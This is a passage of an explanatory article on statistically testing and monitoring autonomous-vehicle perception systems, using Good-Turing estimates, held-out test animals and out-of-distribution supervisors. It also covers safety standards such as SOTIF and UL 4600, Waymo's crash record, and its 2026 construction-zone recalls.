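If a detector misses a share p of deer, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 4.9%. A detector that misses 1% of deer or more would rarely produce such a clean test, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives a shortcut called the rule of three:

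upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n

Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is a worst case, so the true miss rate may be lower. A detector that misses one deer in 500 would more likely than not detect all 300 deer in the test. One miss in 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 encounters without a miss.

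Video frames do not count as independent encounters, because misses tend to persist from one frame to the next. If the test consists of 30 frames each of ten deer, n is ten and the limit is about 26%. The testers also need a way to notice misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. On a road, a deer that neither the detector nor a person noticed is not counted.

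The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages. If 270 of the deer appeared by day and 30 at night, the limit for night is about 10%. For kangaroos, n is zero, so the rule gives no limit, and the test is compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 100%.

Testers who know the miss rate in each condition can predict the overall rate for a new mix of conditions, as in the earlier example of deer by day and night. In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) tried this with a pedestrian detector. They measured its performance on 10,000 BDD100K images, then predicted it for other parts of the dataset with different mixes of features such as light, weather and type of street. For pedestrians in the road, the predictions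 were off by 2 to 5%. On two other datasets, the bias was 10% or less. The method assumes that the miss rate within each condition stays the same and that the detector always fails in untested conditions.

### Estimating how often new kinds of animal appear

The equation for error in use included q, the share of inputs unlike the test set, which an ordinary test does not measure. A log of past encounters can provide an estimate of part of it. The method comes from Good and Turing, who developed it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It divides the number of types seen exactly once, f₁, by the number of observations, n:

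chance that the next encounter is with a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If a fleet has logged 10,000 animal encounters, 40 of them with types that appear only once in the log, the estimated chance that the next encounter is with an unlogged type is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%. At 1,000 encounters a day, the fleet should expect about four a day with types it has never logged.

This works because we can remove any one encounter from the log and treat it as the next one. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 only if it appeared once in the full log, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters.

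The estimate assumes the encounters are independent draws from a distribution that does not change, and that someone has recorded each one under the right type. The second condition is hard to meet if the log comes from the detector's own output, because a detector that misses unfamiliar animals, or logs a moose as a pedestrian, removes the rare types the formula counts. The estimate is then too low, so people or another sensor need to check the log.

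Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) emphasise in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* that the estimate is also unstable in small samples. A log of 1,000 encounters with four types seen only once gives the same 0.4%, but two more or two fewer such types by chance would change it to 0.6% or 0.2%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a type. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) applied the method to wearable motion sensors. One dataset had 14 types when sorted by activity, and 78 when also sorted by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With still finer types, they estimated that about 95% of use would fall into types with fewer than five examples. Similarly, a road log may contain thousands of deer but only one at night in snow. Sorting by species alone gives an estimate relevant to gaps in the class list, while also sorting by light and weather gives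 one relevant to covariate shift.

The figure of four a day applies only to the near future, because a new type stops being new once it is in the log. Good and Toulmin extended the method to longer forecasts:

expected number of new types = t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

Here f₂ is the number of types seen twice, f₃ is the number seen three times, and t is the size of the future sample divided by the size of the log. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates the formula with the butterfly collector Corbet, who had trapped 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Using the fifteen counts in the paper's table, the formula predicts 75 new species for another two years of trapping (t = 1). For another four years (t = 2), it predicts 8,388, or minus 188,220 if the last count is left out. Vipulanandan and colleagues explain that the formula performs well up to t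 = 1 but can become unstable beyond that. The fleet's log covers ten days, so it supports a forecast for about ten more.

Even a good estimate covers only the combined frequency of all new types. The rule of three can again give an upper limit for one animal named in advance. If the fleet has had 10,000 encounters and none involved a kangaroo, kangaroos make up at most about 0.03% of encounters, or roughly one every three days. This limit applies to how often the cars meet a kangaroo and doesn't measure how often they fail to detect one.

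### Moving from Sweden to Australia

If the fleet's log comes from Sweden, none of these limits holds in Australia. Kangaroos account for 80% of animal collisions there. If their share of encounters is similar, a fleet with 1,000 encounters a day would meet about 800 kangaroos on its first day, whereas the prediction from the Swedish log was four encounters with any new type. A longer Swedish log would make the prediction more precise but no more accurate for Australia, because the animals there come from a different distribution.

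The cautious rule that O'Brien and colleagues use assigns kangaroos a 100% miss rate. With a 1% miss rate for everything else, the predicted overall miss rate is 80.2%. This may be far too pessimistic, since the detector might find many kangaroos and label them as deer or pedestrians, but it shows how much of what the detector will encounter has not been tested. The 1% is optimistic, because the other animals also appear in unfamiliar light and vegetation.

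A test fleet in Australia that encountered kangaroos 800 times a day would collect the 300 encounters it needs for a 1% limit in nine hours. Collecting 300 encounters with an animal it meets once a month would take 25 years, and by then the detector and the roads would both have changed.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Companies can also count miles without a serious accident, which avoids sorting hazards into types. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles they would need. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula behind the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years.

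That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate as low as that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show a low death rate before release by test-driving alone.

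Lorenzo Strigini objected that the calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car. In a message that Koopman quotes, he argued that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so it is more useful to ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already have. Counting that earlier confidence can reduce the number of miles needed, but the result then depends on how good the earlier evidence was. A developer who had tested only in Sweden would have little earlier evidence about kangaroos.

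### Why a heavy tail slows improvement

Test-driving also lets engineers find and fix hazards, but this helps little if there are very many kinds. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it would meet each kind about ten times if there were 100 equally common kinds, but only 1% of the kinds if there were 100,000. Fixing that 1% would increase the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles.

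The Good-Turing estimate could help a company tell which case it is in. The car records about 1,000 surprises in the billion miles either way, so the failure rate looks the same. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost none will appear exactly once, but if there are 100,000, about 990 will, so roughly 99% of the next surprises will be of a new kind. Real hazards vary in frequency, and engineers may disagree about which ones belong together, but if most failures in the log are unique, fixing them one by one will probably achieve little.

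Koopman also assumes in his example that fixes work. In his later essay on edge cases, he warns that retraining may not correct a known problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He argues that companies need to catch only enough rare hazards to make the remaining risk acceptable.

### What Waymo's 271 million miles show

The best evidence on that remaining risk comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

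A smaller independent study supports this finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Some critics object that the average human-driven car is older and lacks modern automatic braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That probably explains little of the gap, since Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

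The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not meet their test, which requires a record with no deaths. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Kalra and Paddock count deaths regardless of fault, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

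The record shows that all the surprises Waymo's cars met in these cities, common and rare, together caused few injuries. This strongly counters the claim that a long tail must make driverless cars more dangerous than people, but it is weak evidence about any one kind of object. If an object appeared in a car's lane once every 10 million miles, and Waymo's cars always hit it and injured someone, that would add about 27 crashes over 271 million miles to the roughly 182 injury crashes in the record. The reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. For rare objects, this arithmetic supports Koopman's complaint, reported by Infobae, that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases.

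The figures are even less informative about animals because they count injuries to road users and airbag deployments. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 serious crashes, including one in Phoenix in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car that had braked and changed lanes for a dog. Waymo's totals include that crash, even though the car responded to the dog, but would leave out the death of the cat KitKat. The totals also reflect the whole service, including lidar, radar and remote staff who help with unusual situations, so they don't measure how well a camera model recognises anything.

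Waymo's injury crash rate was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas it analysed, which suggests its performance carries over between large US cities. But the results cover only surface streets in places with little snow. Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so many of them have no published result yet.

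A short driving record proves little, even if it includes no serious crashes. Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Austin, 21 million miles without such a crash give an upper limit of 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17.

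New software raises the same difficulty. Waymo assesses each release separately before using it, but pools the miles from all releases because splitting them would leave too few for reliable comparisons. An update could therefore make the cars worse at detecting a rare animal without noticeably changing the pooled results. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have to run one unchanged release for about 16 months without a death to meet Kalra and Paddock's minimum.

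## Testing and monitoring a deployed perception system

Safe miles accumulate too slowly to show whether a detector will work in a new country, so developers have to look for failures before release and keep looking afterwards. Suppose the maker of the car designed for Swedish country roads wants to sell it in rural Australia. In this version, the detector has four animal classes (moose, deer, horse and cow), and a supervisor flags inputs that look unfamiliar. The car and all its test results are hypothetical. Developers would follow nearly the same steps for a roadside camera that triggers a warning sign instead of braking.

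### Two lists and a grid

The team first lists every class the detector can output and every condition in the car's operational design domain (ODD), then counts the training images for each condition. The count is zero for unlit roads through dry scrub. The team also lists the large animals that live near those roads, including kangaroos, wallabies, emus and camels, none of which has a class. Finally, it specifies how the car should respond to them, such as by braking for any animal taller than 30 centimetres in the lane, whatever its label. The team needs this rule to decide whether a kangaroo labelled "deer" counts as a failure.

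Familiar and unfamiliar inputs need separate scores. If the detector misses 2% of 900 familiar animals and 40% of 100 unfamiliar kangaroos, the pooled miss rate is 5.8%, which describes neither group. Adding familiar animals to the test would lower the pooled rate even if the detector stayed the same.

A bad score in Australia could be due to the animals or the surroundings. The team therefore changes one at a time, much as Fail2Drive pairs routes that differ in a single respect. The team puts a cow dummy and a kangaroo dummy on a Swedish road and then an Australian one, at the same distance and in the same light. The table gives the share of runs in which the detector draws a box around the dummy early enough for the car to stop.

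| | Swedish road | Australian road |
|---|---|---|
| Cow dummy | 98% | 93% |
| Kangaroo dummy | 80% | 60% |

The new road alone lowers the detector's score by 5 percentage points, and the new animal alone lowers it by 18. If the two effects added up, the detector would score 75% on the kangaroo in Australia, but it scores 60%. Changing one factor at a time identifies causes, but it can underestimate how badly the detector does when several factors change together. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations. The team can't stage them all, so it starts with those that are both common and dangerous, such as a kangaroo at dusk.

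### Holding out whole animals

The team can estimate how the detector treats animals that are not on its list by holding out an animal already in its dataset. It trains a second version without moose images and tests that version on moose. An ordinary random split doesn't test this, because it puts moose images in both the training set and the test set.

The team has to remove the moose images, because deleting only the labels would teach the second version to treat moose as background. It should also hold out similar animals as a group, since a detector that has learned deer will probably find many moose. For example, the full detector might find 95% of moose, a version trained without moose 82%, and a version trained without any hoofed animals 55%. The last figure is the most useful guide to how well the detector would find kangaroos, but it is still rough, because an upright kangaroo may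 look more like a pedestrian than a moose does.

Most detectors start from a network pretrained on a large photo collection, which probably contains moose and kangaroos. An animal left out of the road training data may therefore still have appeared in pretraining. Testing with that animal is a fair test of this car, which will ship with the same pretraining, but a weaker test of how the car would treat an object that was in neither dataset.

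### Dummies, simulators and the car's response

A foam kangaroo on a towed sled lets the team brake a real car in front of it, at the same distance, fifty times in a row. But fifty runs with one dummy show little about how the system handles differences between kangaroos. Foam also has no body heat for a thermal camera to detect, and it may reflect radar differently from an animal. The sled doesn't reproduce hopping, the movement that disrupted Volvo's distance estimates. Filming live animals in a reserve, as Volvo did, captures real movement and fur, but the team can't drive at them at 90 km/h to test braking.

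In a simulator, the team can vary the distance, speed and light thousands of times, but the team should first recreate some of the staged runs. If the detector finds the dummy at 70 metres on the track and at 95 metres in the simulator, the simulated images are too easy, and a miss rate measured on them would be too low. It makes sense to search for failures in simulation and confirm them on the track. Neither method covers behaviour that nobody thought to program or stage.

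In each run, the team records what the detector outputs and what the car does. The figures below assume the same speed and braking as the earlier calculations, so the car needs 57 metres to stop.

| Run | Label | Car's response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo in the lane, boxed at 80 m as "deer" | Wrong | Stops 23 m short | Pass |
| Cow in the lane, boxed at 45 m as "cow" | Right | Hits it at 47 km/h | Fail |
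| Kangaroo in the lane, no box, but lidar finds an obstacle at 60 m | None | Stops 3 m short | Pass for the car, fail for the detector |
| Plastic bag in the lane, boxed at 70 m as "deer" | Wrong | Emergency stop | Fail |

Scoring only the labels would reverse the verdicts on the first two runs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator, describes a real fault of the second kind in Waymo cars. On a faster road, a car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but still not stop. A test of flood detection alone would have counted that as a success.

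### When the unknowns become known

A test on unfamiliar animals is reliable only until the developers use those animals to make decisions about the detector. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 100 kangaroo pictures, and each version would find 80% of kangaroos in the long run. Some versions will score higher by chance, and if their errors are independent, the best will score about 87%. The developers pick that version and report 87%, but it finds 80% of kangaroos on the road. Versions of one detector tend to make similar errors, which reduces the exaggeration but does not eliminate it.

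The larger problem is that developers adjust the detector in response to test results. After a poor result on kangaroos, they might lower the threshold until most of the kangaroos exceed it, or add pictures of similar animals to the outliers used in training. Both are reasonable ways to improve the car. But from then on, the kangaroo score measures how well the detector handles an animal its developers prepared it for, and gives much less information about how it would handle unanticipated animals such as emus.

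Developers can train an anomaly detector on a test's "unknown" object classes without looking at the test. All 20 classes of Pascal VOC, the source of the pasted objects in Fishyscapes Static, are also COCO classes, including cow, sheep and horse. COCO cut-outs used to train a detector may therefore include other examples of every kind of "unknown" object in that test.

Testing works better when the developers can't see the test data. Hodge and colleagues call for verification data that is kept separate from the training data and unavailable while the model learns, and for independent testers to check the model before deployment. Our team could reserve several animals for its testers, perhaps emus, camels, wombats and wild pigs, keep them hidden from the developers, and use one to test each release. Once the developers have seen the emu results, emus count as known, and the testers need a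 new animal. Developers can still learn a little about a hidden test set if they can submit unlimited versions and see a score each time.

### Testing the supervisor

A supervisor rejects the inputs it rates as strangest. The team can test it by plotting the error on accepted inputs against coverage, the share of inputs accepted. If the supervisor is useful, this error falls quickly as coverage shrinks.

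Suppose the detector makes errors on 60 of 1,000 Swedish frames, and the 100 frames the supervisor scores as strangest contain 40 of those errors. Rejecting those 100 leaves 20 errors in 900 frames, so the error rate falls from 6% to 2.2% at 90% coverage. Suppose that in Australia the detector makes errors on 250 of 1,000 frames, and the strangest 100 contain only 30 of them. Rejecting those lowers the error rate only from 25% to 24.4%. Rejecting 100 frames at random would have removed about 25 errors, so the supervisor is barely better than chance. The team has to count a frame with a missed animal as an error, or those misses will not appear on the curve.

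In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) plotted risk-coverage curves for three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. Their monitor rejected a pixel if the Mahalanobis distance between its class probabilities and those of correctly labelled training pixels of the same class was too large. They defined risk as one minus intersection over union, and set example requirements of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage.

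The table shows how much of each dataset the networks could still label at 15% risk. PSPNet and DeepLab are two network designs, and the DeepLab versions differ in the network that extracts their features.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation (Germany) | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
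| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

On new Cityscapes images, the networks started with a risk of about 18 to 20%, and the supervisor brought it down to 15% by excluding less than 2% of the pixels. On BDD100K, a dataset of US streets, the same 15% limit left almost no pixels. Even the best network could cover half the pixels only if the accepted risk rose to 28.6%. BDD100K uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a difference in classes can't explain the worse results. Henriksson and colleagues point to differences in the scenes and cameras, and note that some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead. On A2D2, a dataset from the carmaker Audi, finer-grained labels may have added to the apparent errors.

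These results are best-case because Henriksson and colleagues set the range of thresholds separately for each image, which they describe as infeasible in use. With PSPNet, a stricter threshold sometimes increased the risk, because the supervisor rejected correct pixels faster than wrong ones. PSPNet was the most accurate network on Cityscapes, but DeepLab with ResNet was the most accurate on every other dataset. A network chosen from tests in Sweden could therefore be the wrong one for use in Australia.

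A supervisor's performance also depends on the network it monitors. An earlier study of small photographs, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), combined three supervisors with four networks. One supervisor, OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed as a replacement for softmax, separated random noise from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.95 on one network and 0.06, far worse than chance, on another. Noise is an artificial test, but a gap this wide is a good reason to retest the supervisor whenever the network changes.

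### SOTIF and the other standards

A perception system can miss a kangaroo even when its camera and computer are working correctly. ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), is the standard for such hazards. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, but it fits neural networks poorly. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) reports that, for the most safety-critical functions, about two-thirds of the software techniques in ISO 26262 either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. One such technique is to corrupt a value on purpose and observe how the software responds. Corrupting one random parameter in a network with millions of them reveals little about the network's robustness.

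SOTIF sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the car in Australia, the groups might include the following scenarios.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cow by day, which the car stops for | A kangaroo at dusk, which the car missed in tests |
| Unknown | A loose alpaca, which nobody has considered but the car would stop for | A camel lying on warm tarmac at night, which nobody has considered and the car would hit |

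The aim is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Once engineers find an unknown hazard, they can make the scenario safe by fixing the car or keeping it away from the conditions involved. In their 2022 paper, Henriksson and colleagues argue that this process should lead to a formal requirement for a supervisor, since inputs too different from the training data are a major hazard. Engineers can use a curve of risk against coverage to put numbers in that requirement.

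Nobody can list every unknown hazard that a deployed perception system will meet. The Good-Turing method can estimate how often new kinds of animal will turn up, but it can't predict that one of them will be a camel. Any argument that the remaining unknown hazards are rare enough will therefore always depend partly on how hard the developers searched.

ISO first published SOTIF in January 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues quickly to meet demand and must either turn into a full standard within six years or withdraw. SOTIF became a full standard in 2022. ISO published a PAS for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024, so it has until the end of 2030 to convert or withdraw that document. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety requirements for a learned component, the data used to train and test it, the argument that it is safe enough,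 and monitoring after release. Before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, Henriksson criticised both SOTIF and the planned PAS for not explaining how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

Under UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The argument has to address topics listed in the standard. The developer also defines indicators that would show, once the product is in service, if an assumption in the argument is false. For the car in Australia, one such assumption is that the detector spots kangaroos early enough, and one indicator is the number of late braking events near animals.

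UN vehicle regulations are legally binding in the countries that apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. It requires manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to monitor and report serious incidents after sale. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, intended for adoption in 2026, that combines a safety case, audits, tests and in-service reporting. In the United States, California's updated regulations include tougher safety criteria for permits and broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. They also let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars may not enter, which a car can check against a map.

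None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for animals. Each developer has to propose and defend its own figure, so two companies could follow the same standard and accept quite different risks.

### Fallback, logging and retraining

Rejecting an input makes the car safer only if the system acts on the rejection. Henriksson and colleagues, in their work on driving datasets, say that rejection shows a prediction is uncertain and that the vehicle should then proceed with caution. The team has to decide in advance what caution means. If a solid-looking patch in the lane belongs to no known class, the car should brake. If the whole scene has looked unfamiliar for ten seconds, the car can slow from 90 to 60 km/h. Handing control to a person is suitable when night falls, but takes too long when a kangaroo appears. A roadside camera that no longer recognises its own view can switch its sign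 to a permanent animal warning and report a fault.

After release, the team needs records of the detector's mistakes, which can't all come from the detector's own output. The system can save footage when the car brakes hard, the driver takes over, or lidar finds an obstacle with no matching camera box. These triggers can miss animals that nobody noticed, so the team should also review randomly chosen footage. Suppose the cars record 50,000 hours in a month, and reviewers watch a random 500 hours and find three missed kangaroos. The best estimate for the month is 300 missed kangaroos, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 880.

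Hodge and colleagues recommend writing an update strategy before deployment. It should set out how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact, and fix the cause. Our team might first respond to a cluster of missed kangaroos by restricting the cars to daylight. Waymo responded to floods in a similar way, tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps while it worked on a full remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

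The team then adds a kangaroo class, retrains the detector, and repeats the whole test, including the Swedish half. Retraining changes weights that all classes share, so it could improve results on kangaroos but worsen them on deer at night. The team also retests the supervisor, replacing kangaroos with another species from the sealed reserve, because the report now groups kangaroos with the familiar animals.

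A software update meant to improve one behaviour can also introduce a fault in another. Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses covered software from its 20 August release that year up to its 5 November release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. That suggests the August update introduced the fault or made it worse. Waymo found the first event listed, on 22 September, through its own field monitoring. A car had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then driven on before the bus had folded away its stop arm. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was deployed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

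### Waymo's construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 is the best-documented recent case of failures found after deployment. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own chronology. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again.

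Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is a planning fault, which better recognition alone would not fix. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that one passenger recalled construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said his car "sped up".

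In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

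The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins adds that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three more cars entered a coned-off area a few days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles dates an incident involving three cars to 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). If both reports describe the same incident, it happened before the software change and is not evidence that the change failed.

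On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, though it kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. It reported no injuries or collisions in the recent construction-zone incidents. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed lanes but was still developing a remedy.

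A second recall filed that day concerned manual traffic control. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The two recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Cones and closure signs are common objects, and these freeways were part of Waymo's service. In SOTIF terms, construction zones were a known hazard by April at the latest. Waymo treated the problems as fixed in June, but the autumn events showed that at least some were not. Those events are stronger evidence about how hard it is to confirm a repair than about unfamiliar objects. They are not a clean test of the June repair, because the June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the autumn events involved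 both the fifth and sixth. Waymo had also expanded its service area in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

Waymo's monitoring led to a committee meeting the day after the first cluster of events, but confirming the repair from road data would have taken much longer. The 13 events in the June recall happened on only three days, and several cars entering construction zones on the same day don't count as independent failures because they share software. Three bad days in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May is about one every 13 days, and the rate in normal service was probably higher because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time. By the rule of three, it would take about 38 days of normal freeway service without an event to show with 95% confidence that bad days had become any rarer, and more than a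 year to show a tenfold improvement.

California has made Waymo's return conditional on evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Staged closures can supply much of that evidence sooner than real ones, especially if someone other than Waymo's developers chooses where the cones go.
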